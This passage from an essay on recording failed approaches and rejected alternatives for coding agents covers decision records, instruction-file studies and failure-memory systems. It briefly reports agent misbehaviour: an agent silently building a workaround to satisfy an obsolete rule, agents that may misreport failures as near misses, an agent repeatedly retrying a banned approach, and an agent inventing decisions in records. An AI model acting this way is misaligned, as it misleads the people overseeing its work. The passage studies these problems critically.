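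This only works if every session records its retry. Otherwise each new session finds only the original failure, starts again from 0.2 and spends another three hours. Even when the calculation is favourable, a prohibition stands until someone with the authority withdraws it.

### Bans that expire

Tabu search, which Fred Glover introduced in 1986, uses temporary bans. It is for problems with too many possible solutions to check, such as planning a delivery route. The program starts with one route and considers small changes, such as swapping two stops. At each step it makes the best change available, even if every change makes the route longer. This lets it leave a route that no small change can improve but that is not the shortest overall.

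Tabu search bans the reversal of recent changes for a set number of steps, because otherwise the program would often undo a change at the next step and keep returning to the same solutions. It lifts a ban early if the forbidden move would produce a better result than any found so far. This exception is called the aspiration criterion. A result better than all earlier ones cannot be one the program has already found, so the reason for the ban does not apply.

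For example, the program swaps two stops and the route grows from 100 to 103 kilometres. A rule then bans it from swapping them back for seven steps. Four steps later, after other changes, swapping them back would give a route of 97 kilometres. That would be the shortest route so far, so the program makes the swap despite the ban.

An agent could borrow both rules, but neither transfers perfectly. A route planner can calculate the length of a forbidden route before choosing it. An agent often cannot know whether Redis will keep the jobs until it runs a test, so it has to estimate q instead of making the exact comparison. The length of the ban is also hard to choose. The company changed its hosting plan four months after the revert. With a one-month ban, the team would have run about three useless tests before then, at three hours each. With a one-year ban, it would have gone without Redis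 eight months longer than necessary.

When the team knows why an approach failed, a condition for lifting the ban is better than an expiry date. An expiry date is more useful when nobody knows the cause, because there is no condition to check and the ban could otherwise last forever.

### Naming the condition

Agents can also be told to include the conditions in their notes. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues built this instruction into Rollback-Induced Reflection, a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in a task after a mistake but lets it keep what it learned.

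The system saves a checkpoint of the environment's state and the agent's context before every action. A reviewer, which uses the same model as the agent, checks progress at intervals or when the agent asks for a rollback. If the reviewer finds that the attempt has gone wrong, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. It updates a separate memory, restores the checkpoint, and lets the agent continue with the updated memory in its instructions.

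That memory has four parts:

- The task objective, which stays the same throughout.
- The environment model, which contains observed facts, possibilities that evidence has ruled out, and what actions and tools can do. It grows as the agent learns more.
- The attempt history, which lists what earlier attempts achieved and how. It also grows, but its entries describe the past and do not claim that anything still holds.
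- The failure analysis, which explains why the latest attempt failed under the conditions at the time. The system rewrites it after each rollback.

The memory leaves out the agent's current state, because a rollback would make that information false. If the agent picked up a key before the rollback, it may no longer have the key afterwards, although it still knows where to find one.

The prompt for writing the memory requires every cause of failure to include the condition under which the action failed, because the agent will follow the words literally on its next attempt and "a bare 'X does not work' bans X everywhere". Suppose an agent puts a pot of water on a stove that is switched off. "The stove does not heat water" would keep the agent away from a stove it needs, while "the stove did not heat the water while switched off" shows what to change. The prompt also forbids unsupported claims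 that something is impossible or does not exist. A failed search only shows that the object was not in the places the agent examined.

When several attempts support the same pattern, the system moves that pattern from the failure analysis to the environment model. A single failure remains tied to its conditions unless more evidence supports a broader statement.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 271 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment where agents carry out science experiments, and averaged the results over three runs. The "reflection only" version kept the memory but never restored an earlier state. The "rollback only" version restored earlier states but did not show the agent the reflection.

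| Model | Full system | Reflection only | Rollback only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.75% | 70.48% | 69.37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.70% | 75.64% | 74.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.67% | 33.95% | 35.42% |

With DeepSeek-V3, a basic agent with neither reflection nor rollback completed 67.89 percent of the tasks. Reflection alone added 2.6 percentage points and rollback alone added 1.5, but together they added 8.9. The combination may help because a note about a mistake cannot undo its effects, and an agent that returns to an earlier state without a note may repeat the mistake. When the agent could already roll back, showing it the reflection added 7.4 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 5.5 with Qwen3.8-27B, but only 1.3 with Qwen3-14B, or about three tasks. All three models are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

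These figures do not measure how much the conditional wording contributed. "Rollback only" removes the entire reflection, including useful facts and successful routes, so comparing it with the full system tests the effect of all the notes together. A combination of two older methods for rollback and reflection reached 68.27 percent with DeepSeek-V3, well below the full system, but the two systems also differ in when they review progress and which checkpoint they restore. To isolate the effect of the wording, an experiment would have to give agents the same notes with and without the conditions.

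The system also works only within a single task. When it writes a failure analysis, it has the exact state it is about to restore for the next attempt. An agent that opens a project four months later doesn't have this information. It may read that Redis lost the jobs on a plan that kept no copy on disk, but it still has to find out which plan the company uses now.

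## Design-decision records and the alternatives they list

The notes in Rollback-Induced Reflection only have to last for one task. Notes that people and agents will still read months later need a fixed place and a fixed format. Software designers met both needs long before coding agents existed by using decision records, which are short documents that state a design choice, its context, the alternatives and the consequences.

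### From issue maps to short files

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, or IBIS, for groups working on planning and policy problems. The group records each question as an issue, each possible answer as a position, and each reason for or against a position as an argument. For the job queue, the issue would be "Where should the queue store its jobs?" PostgreSQL and Redis would be positions, and "a restart deletes the waiting jobs" would be an argument against Redis. If the group chooses PostgreSQL, the record still contains Redis and the argument against it.

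Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned the method into a program called gIBIS in 1988. It showed issues, positions and arguments as a linked graph that several people could extend. But writers had to split their thoughts into pieces and label each one. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999) that people tend to avoid systems that demand this, partly because they can't classify an idea they are still forming.

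In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements wanted designers to list rejected alternatives in ordinary project documents, explaining why they had considered each one and why they had dropped it. The designers themselves might wonder about this within weeks, and maintainers would ask the same questions years later. Otherwise, Parnas and Clements thought the documents should read as if the project had moved in an orderly way from requirements to code. They accepted that no real project does, but thought a maintainer needs the final design rather than a history of every wrong turn.

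The best-known format today comes from *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post by the programmer Michael Nygard on the website of the consultancy Cognitect. Nygard describes a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a puzzling decision. The newcomer can accept it blindly, which does harm if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly, which may damage something the decision protected. An agent in a new session can make the same mistakes. It might obey "never use Redis" after the hosting plan that ruled Redis out has been replaced, or move the queue to Redis while the old plan is still in place.

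The Python programming language does this publicly. Anyone who wants to change the language writes a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), and the guidelines ask for a "Rejected Ideas" section that gives the reason for each rejection, partly to stop people from raising the same ideas again. Rejected proposals also stay online. In 2007, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, rejected his own proposal for a "switch" statement, which chooses between several branches of code, because a quick poll at a conference had found no popular support. Python's steering council accepted a more powerful "match" statement in 2021. The earlier rejection did not prevent this, and its stated reason, a lack of support, could change.

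### A record for the job queue

Nygard's record has five parts: a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. The context describes the relevant facts neutrally, and the consequences include the bad ones. The status is "proposed", "accepted", "deprecated" or "superseded". A record is one or two pages long, is kept in the repository with the code, and has a number that the team never reuses.

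None of the five parts of Nygard's format is for alternatives, so a writer can complete the form without mentioning an alternative such as Redis. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) attributes the format's popularity to how little work it requires of a team, and notes that it expresses complex decisions less well than older, longer templates. A later template, Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR), includes a list of the options considered.

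Nygard expected changes in a project's context to make clear when an old decision needed changing. But a reader would have to compare every fact in the recorded context with the present situation. A separate line stating what would reopen the question makes this check much quicker. The record below has Nygard's five parts, the alternative, and that line.

> **12. Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL**
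>
> Status: Accepted, 4 March 2026.
>
> Context: We must not lose jobs. After that, we want few systems to maintain and then, if possible, a faster queue. Our hosting plan keeps no copy of Redis data on disk.
>
> Decision: We will keep the job queue in PostgreSQL.
>
> Alternative: Redis is faster, but when we tried it on 3 March, all waiting jobs disappeared at every restart. It would also be one more system to maintain.
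>
> Reopen if: Our hosting plan starts keeping a copy of Redis data on disk.
>
> Consequences: Jobs survive a restart, but the queue stays slower than it would be in Redis. This decision does not cover other uses of Redis, such as caching.

If the condition is met, Redis is worth reconsidering but may still be the wrong choice, because it would be one more system to maintain. The last sentence limits the rejection's scope so that an agent does not also rule out a Redis cache.

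In July, the company changes its hosting plan. By then the queue has grown, and customers wait up to an hour for receipts. The team tests Redis on a separate server and writes a new record:

> **19. Move the job queue to Redis**
>
> Status: Accepted, 9 July 2026. Supersedes record 12.
>
> Context: Our new hosting plan writes every change in Redis to disk. We restarted a test server 20 times with jobs waiting and lost none. Receipts arrive late, so speed now matters more to us than having few systems.
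>
> Decision: We will move the job queue to Redis. The head of operations has withdrawn the instruction of 5 March.
>
> Alternative: We could use PostgreSQL, which we already maintain, but it is too slow for the current number of jobs.
>
> Reopen if: The hosting plan stops writing every change to disk.
>
> Consequences: Receipts will arrive sooner, but we will have to maintain and monitor Redis.

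Superseding a record means replacing it with a newer one while keeping the old one readable. When record 19 supersedes record 12, the team changes only the status line of record 12, to "Superseded by record 19, 9 July 2026". An agent that finds record 12 first can then tell that it no longer applies. Some tools make this change automatically. In an example from JDriven's *Lightweight Architecture Decision Records* (2018), a team replaces version 4.12 of a testing library with version 5, and the tool links the two records to each other.

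### How agents find the records

Coding agents load the instruction file when they start, but open a file in the decisions folder only if something leads them to it. *Coding agents love decision records*, a post on Duncan Davidson's website, includes the instructions he puts in AGENTS.md for this purpose. The instructions require agents to treat accepted records as binding, proposed ones as background and superseded ones as history. If a task conflicts with an accepted record, the agent must stop, discuss which of the two should change, and suggest a change.

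Davidson added the duty to stop because he had seen agents follow obsolete records too faithfully. One outdated record still described a way of storing data as mandatory. The agent built an extra layer of code so that a new feature would technically comply, and didn't point out the mismatch. This is a clear case of Nygard's blind acceptance, though it is one developer's experience and he doesn't name the model.

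Those instructions cover how an agent should treat a record, but the agent also has to know which record to open. A team can put an index in the instruction file, with a line such as "12: job queue stays in PostgreSQL, Redis rejected; read before changing how jobs are stored." It can also put the record's number in a comment at the top of the queue's source file, where an agent will see it when it starts to edit. In code review, the team can require every change to the queue to cite the record it follows or supersedes, so that a reviewer notices if the agent never looked.

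Each method has gaps. An index of 200 decisions would fill the whole length that Anthropic recommends for an instruction file. A code comment can't cover a rejected feature that the team never built, because there is no code to comment on. A citation in review comes after the agent has done the work, though before the change reaches customers.

*Lore* puts the alternatives in commit messages instead. Its format adds labelled lines at the end of a message, such as "Rejected: Background refresh on timer | race condition". Before editing a file, the agent runs a command that lists the recorded decisions for that file. The explanation stays attached to the change it describes, and an agent can write it while the reasons are still in its context window. But a team can't mark an old commit message as superseded without rewriting the project's history, so a reader has to find the later commit that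 overturned it. Lore also leaves decisions that affect many parts of a program to separate records.

### What the records cost

Developers who have used decision records tend to like them. Nygard reports that six to ten developers had joined or left projects that used the format at his firm, and that all of them appreciated the context it gave. In an experience report published by the Agile Alliance, Joe Runde recalls spending his first two months at IBM sorting through requirements and chasing people by chat, email and phone to find out what his team could build. His colleague Michael Keeling adopted Nygard's format in response. These accounts come from people who chose the method, so they show that it can work but not how often.

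For agents, the main advantage of a decision record over a private memory store is that it goes through the same review as code. If an agent writes that the team rejected Redis because it was slow, and that wasn't the reason, a colleague can correct it before the record is merged. Git then keeps every later change to the text, along with its author.

The most common problem is that teams write few decision records or none. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) cites earlier research in which roughly half of the repositories with decision records had only one to five. A post on tianpan.co (2026) argues that most teams dismissed the practice as bureaucracy a decade ago, but that agents have made it more worthwhile because they reopen settled questions much faster than people do.

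Agents can also write decision records, but they may record decisions that nobody made. *GADR* (2026) tested an agent that drafts these records from meeting transcripts. Senior developers identified 23 decisions in five transcripts, and the agent's 17 records covered about 18 of them, but the agent sometimes presented a tentative discussion as an accepted decision. In one case, it also wrongly listed Lambda, Amazon's service for running code without managing a server, as a rejected alternative. An agent reading that record months later would have no reason to doubt it and might avoid Lambda, although nobody had decided against it. Someone who attended the meeting could correct the error in seconds.

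Records also grow. In *Architecture Decision Record*, Martin Fowler recommends a single page with links to any supporting material. Davidson found that agents allowed to update records preserved the whole discussion, turning every clarification into an amendment that explained why it was there. He now tells them to keep only the current text and leave the history to git, which makes a record quicker to read but the old reasons harder to find. Superseding a record with a new one keeps the old reasons visible but leaves more files to search. A team that edits records in place should at least keep the rejected alternatives in the current text, since an agent that sees no mention of Redis has no reason to search the history for it.

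### Do written instructions help agents?

Most of the evidence concerns instruction files as a whole, and the studies mostly measure whether agents complete a task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects without instruction files, and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. A solution counted as correct if it passed the tests.

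Instruction files written by the models lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 percent. Chance could explain all three differences, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23 percent and the developers' files by up to 19 percent, because agents explored more and ran more tests. In the version of the paper's summary on their research group's website, Gloaguen and colleagues write that the files generally reduce success, but in the version on the ICLR conference site they report no improvement. The figures in the latest version of the paper show no clear effect on success in either direction.

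The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise. So a line in the file can change what an agent does without changing how many tests it passes. This matters for rejected alternatives because tests can miss them. A Redis queue, for example, would pass any test that doesn't restart the server.

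In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate 124 pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. The file lowered the median running time by 28.64 percent, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens by 16.58 percent. Median total tokens hardly changed, because agents read far more than they write. The pull requests were all small, with at most 100 lines in five files. The researchers did not score correctness, except to check that 50 of the results were real attempts at the task.

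The largest effect in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) came from a warning that one project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Khatri ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, three times under each of three conditions: no guidance, the full AGENTS.md, or a set of files to consult when needed. In the project with the slow test suite, Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with AGENTS.md, and 1.7 times with the separate files. Its running time fell by about 24 percent. The warning is close to negative knowledge, since it spares the agent from running the suite to learn that it is slow. But the result comes from only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex showed no such gain.

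Guidance barely changed success rates in Khatri's study. Claude solved 53.3 percent of its attempts without guidance and 55.6 percent with either AGENTS.md or the separate files. Codex solved 58.8 percent without guidance, 56.9 percent with AGENTS.md and 52.9 percent with the separate files. The study was so small that it would have missed a 30-point effect almost half the time. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more useful. In those attempts, the agents had mostly made programming errors or chosen the wrong design, and no fact from the instruction file would have helped.

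A file can also make results worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on 20 small repositories. The agents passed 98.2 percent of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9 percent with one. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, which fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to add keys that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. Unlike Codex, the other three agents put the task first. Decision records can conflict in the same way, especially if a team forgets to mark old ones as superseded.

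None of these experiments tested decision records, and ordinary instruction files give few of the reasons that a decision record would. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, of which 26.3 percent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Of the projects with such files, 77.8 percent prohibited something, but 74.0 percent of all directives came without a reason, and only 10.8 percent of the projects cited an incident or other evidence. The typical file is therefore much closer to "Do not use Redis" than to record 12. These estimates are approximate because Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the statements, and its topic labels often differed from a human reviewer's, but the gap is large enough that the comparison still holds.

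### Do the files match the code?

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared two kinds of statements in 3,602 instruction files with the code of 3,346 open-source projects. They checked 41,090 references to files and folders and estimate that 2.2 percent were wrong, compared with 3.5 percent in README files, which developers write for people. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6 percent of the correct references went out of date. Developers or their agents fixed 61 percent of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code, and the rest tended to stay wrong.

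Rules about the design were less accurate. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. At least 33 (18 percent) were already broken when they were written, mostly by older code. One project's file prohibited agents from using an interface library because the team was removing it. The code used the library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the time of the study, so the rule described a goal the team was still working towards. A decision record can state how much of the code already follows the decision, so that an agent that sees the library throughout the code doesn't conclude that the team never rejected it.

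The check covered only statements that a program can compare with the code, such as whether a folder exists. The repository does not record whether the hosting plan still keeps no copy of Redis data on disk, so nothing in a commit would prompt anyone to update record 12 if the plan changed. The good results for file paths therefore do not show that the reasons behind rejected alternatives stay accurate.

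### A rejected fix that passed the tests

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repeated a fix the developers of Django, a web framework, had tried and withdrawn. The first fix used a function called distinct() to remove duplicate results from a database search. It passed the tests, but developers found that it did not work properly with PostgreSQL and reverted it. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared distinct() with two alternatives and chose one of the alternatives. When Yu, Wang and colleagues gave the original problem to Live-SWE-agent, using Gemini 3 Pro, it proposed distinct() and passed every test in the benchmark.

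The explanation for the rejection was in Django's code reviews, not in the task. Yu, Wang and colleagues built SWE-Shield to find out whether such knowledge would help. It is a set of 495 programming issues from six projects, with 1,787 design constraints taken from past reviews. Each constraint, much like a decision record, describes a design problem, one or more possible solutions, the reasons for them and the conditions that suit each. An LLM judges whether a solution satisfies the constraints.

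Agents passed the tests on up to 76 percent of the issues, but at best about half of the solutions satisfied the design constraints. Giving an agent the constraints for its issue lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and the rate stayed above 30 percent. This gain is small given that the guidance was selected to fit the task, and a real agent would have to find the right record first. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, though, and newer ones may make better use of the same text.

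SWE-Shield comes closest to testing decision records, but it does not show whether listing rejected alternatives keeps agents from returning to them. Its constraints cover conventions such as error handling as well as choices between designs, and its score counts violations of both. An agent could improve its score either by avoiding distinct() because of the guidance or by following a naming convention.

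No published experiment appears to have given agents the same decision record with and without its rejected alternatives and counted how often they proposed those alternatives. *Lore* suggests comparing two teams for six months and measuring this rate, among other things, but reports no results. Malo and Qiu also call for a controlled test of repeated failures. Listing the alternatives may or may not lower the rate. The sentence "We will keep the job queue in PostgreSQL" may be enough to stop an agent from proposing Redis, in which case listing Redis mainly helps a reader who wants to reopen the decision. Naming Redis might even lead an agent to propose it when it would otherwise have tried to speed up the existing queue.

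## Structured failure records and how to retrieve them

Teams write decision records about choices they have discussed, but agents fail far more often than teams hold discussions, and few people would write a page about each failed run. Wang has a second agent turn every failed attempt into a short record with fixed fields. The next agent has to respond to those records before it starts.

### A separate agent writes the record

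Wang calls the system a negative knowledge layer. It works in a loop:

1. A research agent tries an approach and fails, leaving behind code, logs and notes.
2. A separate agent, the curator, reads what is left and writes one record about the attempt.
3. The curator adds the record to a bank, a memory store that every agent on the project can read.
4. Before its next experiment, a research agent reads the bank and marks each record as adopted or rejected, with a reason that refers to the failure in the record.
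5. The curator writes a record of that experiment too, and the loop continues.

Wang has a separate curator write up failures because an agent that has just failed may describe the attempt as a near miss. The curator sees only the finished files. This is a sensible precaution, but Wang did not compare the curator with agents that write up their own failures.

Part of the record is free text, and five fields accept only values from a fixed list. For the failed move to Redis, the curator might write:

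| Field | Entry for the job queue | Other allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted route | Move the job queue from PostgreSQL to Redis to make it faster | Free text |
| Observation | All waiting jobs disappeared at every restart | Free text |
| Layer | Method failure | Implementation failure, communication failure |
| Scope | Regime-bound failure | Local failure, general failure |
| Degree | Contradicted | Partial, inconclusive, unstable, artifact-driven, overclaimed |
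| Action | Change method | Retry, narrow claim, abandon route |
| Risk | High risk: false progress | Low risk: omission; medium risk: drift |
| Rationale | The hosting plan keeps no copy of Redis data on disk, so a restart empties the queue | Free text |
| Recommended alternative | Keep the queue in PostgreSQL and look for slow queries | Free text |

"Regime-bound" means the approach fails under certain conditions. A Redis queue could be mistaken for progress because it is faster and passes any test that doesn't restart the server.

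The fixed values make the curator choose a definite answer and let a program sort the records. But "regime-bound" shows only that conditions exist. The condition that matters, the hosting plan, is in the free text, where a program can't easily check it, and the form has no field for the date. The list of layers also has no "unknown" option, so a curator that can't tell a bug from a flaw in the method has to guess, and the record doesn't distinguish that guess from a firm diagnosis.

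*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a format that addresses part of this problem. The format defines a cause of failure as a decision the agent made or did not make, and requires each cause to have a "support" entry describing later events that show the decision was to blame. For the job queue, this could be the log lines showing 40 waiting jobs before a restart and none after. This link from a stored statement to its evidence, called provenance, lets a later agent check the diagnosis instead of trusting it.

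A curator that reads one attempt at a time can also miss patterns across attempts. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent system for Vietnamese education, the agents stored a lesson after each failure, yet 115 of 142 failures resembled at least one later failure. Two failures counted as similar if their error descriptions had a high similarity score, so some pairs may be different mistakes. The paper recommends showing earlier, similar failures to the agent that diagnoses a new one. Wang's curator can do this for repeated attempts at the same task. Its "deep" records cover several failed rounds, adding a list of the routes ruled out and a diagnosis of what the rounds had in common.

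### Adopt or reject

One of Wang's experiments illustrates the response step. The agent had to simulate a steep wave front running into smaller waves, and its first simulation became unstable. The bank contained one record of an amount of artificial smoothing that had kept a steep front stable, and another of a far smaller amount that was safe for gentle waves. The agent adopted the first, rejected the second as much too weak for a steep front, and changed nothing else. Its next simulation passed.

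Rejecting a record was correct there, because its scope did not include steep fronts. But "reject" is ambiguous when the record describes a failure. An agent that rejects the Redis record might mean that it will avoid Redis or that it will ignore the warning. A clearer form would have the agent state whether the record applies to its plan and, if not, which of the record's conditions has changed. After the company moved to a new host, the agent would answer, "It does not apply, because the new plan writes Redis data to disk."

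A written reason can still be a bad one. The Amazon agent that kept trying 100 epochs argued each time that the context had changed, and it could have entered that argument in Wang's form. The form records the argument so that it can be checked, but a person or another agent still has to check it. Prohibitions also need different treatment, because an agent may object to the head of operations' order but should not be able to reject it.

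Wang's experiments do not show how much the step contributes. In the wave simulations, every agent with a bank had to account for its use of the records, so the results combine the effect of having the records with the effect of having to account for using them.

### What the retry experiment can support

Wang's first experiment, the retry test on ScienceAgentBench with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 38 tasks, so each task is worth 2.6 percentage points.

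| Condition | Pass rate | Tasks solved | Memory shown to the agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First attempt | 31.6% | 12 | None |
| Fresh attempt without memory | 31.6% | 12 | None |
| Retry with one record | 36.8% | 14 | 296 tokens |
| Three rounds with raw feedback | 44.7% | 17 | 1,109 tokens |
| Retry with one record of three failed rounds | 47.4% | 18 | 795 tokens |

At best, the agent gained two tasks and lost none when it retried with one record. Even if the record had no effect, two tasks whose results differed would both favour it by chance one time in four. An experiment would need roughly 1,270 tasks per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 31.6 to 36.8 percent, or fewer if both conditions used the same tasks.

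The difference between 17 and 18 tasks is even weaker evidence for condensing failures into a record, because the agent with the condensed record had a fourth attempt. No agent got a fourth attempt with raw feedback, so the additional attempt could account for the additional task.

The difference in length is more reliable. The condensed record is 314 tokens shorter than the raw feedback, but the curator used about 27,000 tokens to write it. If brevity were its only advantage, agents would have to read the record about 86 times to save as many tokens as the curator used. In total, the condensed-record condition used about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000 for raw feedback. Whether agents should store condensed lessons instead of the raw history is a separate question.

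### Records carried over to new problems

The second experiment tested whether records help with problems other than the ones they came from. Wang first had agents stress-test methods for simulating several kinds of waves, which produced 43 negative and 15 positive records. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 then worked on three new problems, with up to three rounds for each. They solved none without any records, one with the positive records, and all three with either the negative records or both kinds together.

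If the negative records had no effect, and the three successes fell at random among the six attempts made with either no bank or the negative bank, all three would fall on the negative side one time in 20. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out, especially as Wang ran each combination only once. The comparison with positive records is also flawed because the negative bank was almost three times as large. In the steep-front problem, the agent noted that the recommended smoothing had already worked on exactly the same starting front, so that success shows little generalisation.

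Wang then tested 30 of the records, 20 negative and 10 positive, on four tasks in a different wave system, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents solved none of the tasks without a bank and two with the old bank. If the bank had no effect, both successes would still fall in the runs that used it about one time in five. A new bank built for that system helped with three tasks, as did the two banks combined.

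On one task, the old bank misled the agent into choosing a family of methods that had worked in the first system. A reversed sign in the new equations made those methods sharpen disturbances that they should have smoothed out. Agents without a bank also failed the task, so the advice did not turn a success into a failure, but it is a clear example of a record of what had worked being applied outside its scope.

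These experiments show that an agent can use a failure record to choose a better next step, and they make it plausible that some failures carry over to related problems. The experiments are too small to show how often this happens or whether structured records work better than plain notes.

### Listing what nobody has tried

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DELTAMEM*, use fewer fields. Their system, DeltaMem, stores experience in two trees, one for how to do tasks and one for facts about the environment. A new entry contains only what differs from the closest existing one. When a task fails, a model writes an entry with three parts, which for the job queue could be:

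> Activation condition: The task is to speed up a job queue, and the agent assumes that Redis keeps waiting jobs through a restart.
>
> Failed: We moved the queue to Redis. All waiting jobs disappeared at every restart.
>
> Unexplored: Faster queries in PostgreSQL; a hosting plan that keeps Redis data on disk.

Labeling untried options "unexplored" is a good idea because it makes clear that nobody has tested them. Wang's "recommended alternative" can look like tested advice even if the curator has only guessed. The "unexplored" label also stops a reader from concluding that every approach has failed.

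DeltaMem finds entries by similarity, as many memory stores do. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors. The system compares the vector of the current task with the vector of every entry, and subtracts a penalty if the entry records a failure:

> score = similarity − 0.05 if the entry is a failure

The agent receives the highest-scoring entry, if it passes a minimum score, along with the entries above it on the same branch. Suppose the agent has to speed up the queue. The Redis failure has a similarity of 0.86, and a successful attempt to speed up a PostgreSQL table has 0.83. The penalty lowers the failure to 0.81, so the success ranks first and the agent may never see the warning. Penalizing failures is reasonable when the agent needs a procedure to follow, but it can hide a warning when the agent's plan closely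 resembles the failure, which is when the agent needs the warning most. A store could avoid this conflict by running separate searches for procedures and warnings.

With DeepSeek-V4-flash, DeltaMem improved overall results in three test environments. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, agents completed 119 of 140 tasks in one set, up from 99 without memory, and 112 of 134 in a less familiar set, up from 107. In ScienceWorld, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in one set and from 0.72 to 0.87 in the other. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 0.37 to 0.63, although another table in the paper gives 0.59 for the full system.

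These gains come from the entire memory, including successes and facts about rooms and appliances. Tan and colleagues tested each tree on its own but never removed only the failure entries. ReasoningBank, which also stores warnings from failures, did worse than no memory in three of the five sets. Storing failures therefore doesn't guarantee better results, and which entries are shown may matter as much as what they contain.

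### Loading every record or searching for a few

Wang limits the length of records so that an entire bank can fit in the agent's context window. At 296 tokens each, 58 records would take about 17,000 tokens, less than 2 percent of a million-token window. Loading them all means that no search can miss the relevant one. A thousand records would take almost 30 percent of the window, and an agent that had to give a reason for adopting or rejecting each one would have to write a thousand reasons before starting work.

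Larger stores need search, but relying on the agent to search is risky because it may not use the tools it has. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) placed four relevant notes in a coding agent's memory store, connected the search tools and included instructions to use them. The agent never opened the store in 114 turns. When the system put an index of the same notes into the context window, the agent opened notes within seconds, and in one run it replaced an obsolete note. All 12 graded runs passed their tests, so the agent could complete this task without the notes.

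An automatic search at the start can also find constraints before the agent breaks them. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant, points out that a search midway through a task may come too late for this. Prohibitions should therefore load at the start whenever they could apply. There are usually fewer of them than failure reports, and missing one can do more harm than reading an irrelevant one.

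A search can return the right record without the exact condition under which it applies. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a user states that Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The memory system returns a vaguer version, that she does so "only during certain visits to places". Asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answers "maybe" when the answer is no. Similarly, the record "Redis can lose jobs on some hosting plans" would leave an agent unsure whether the current plan is affected. The condition needs to be in the same entry as the failure, and any later summary needs to include it.

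An agent can also vary how much it retrieves during a task. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a controller that learns, from successes and failures, when to search memory and how much to return. With GPT-4.1-mini, it raised the average success rate by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over a memory system called G-Memory, while using 11 to 24 percent fewer input tokens. This result covers memories of every kind, but using fewer tokens would also help with warnings, since most warnings are irrelevant to most steps.

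### Searching by the task or by the plan

The best time for an agent to search for failure records is after it has chosen an approach and before it changes any files. For example, if an earlier attempt to move the job queue to Redis failed, a search based on the request "speed up the queue" could miss that failure because the request does not mention Redis. It could instead return notes about slow queries, queue sizes and server costs. A search for the agent's drafted plan, "move the job queue to Redis", is much more likely to find the failure.

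*CoReMem* (2026) argues that a coding agent often discovers what it needs to know only as it explores the code, so a single search based on the task description is not enough. It cites earlier work in which searching separately for each part of a task worked better than searching for the whole task at once. CoReMem's notes include a block that applies only if the next task touches certain files. A program can check that condition without judging similarity. In the running example, this check would bring up the Redis record as soon as the agent tried to edit the queue's code.

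Several systems split retrieval between the start of a task and later steps. *MUSE* (2026), a system for scientific programming, supplies lessons about the overall approach at the start and lessons about details during the run. An LLM decides whether a retrieved lesson justifies a specific change or check. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) searches first by the task, then by each of up to six planned subtasks, and searches again when a function call fails.

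If a warning arrives only after a failure, the agent may already have repeated the mistake. *REM* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent a related document at the start and adds a record of earlier edits and checks after the first failed test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three runs of 99 tasks, agents succeeded in 82 of 297 attempts, compared with 74 without memory. The gain is small, and the records cover more than failures. For the job queue, the agent might never receive the record, because only a test that restarts the server would fail.

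Searching by the planned action can still miss the reason it will fail. In a case from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a model had to predict the result of taking a soap bottle from a bin. The search returned similar attempts that had succeeded, so the model predicted success, but the action did nothing. A search for "move the queue to Redis" could return five successful uses of Redis from other projects and rank them above the one failure on this hosting plan.

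### Why similarity search handles negation badly

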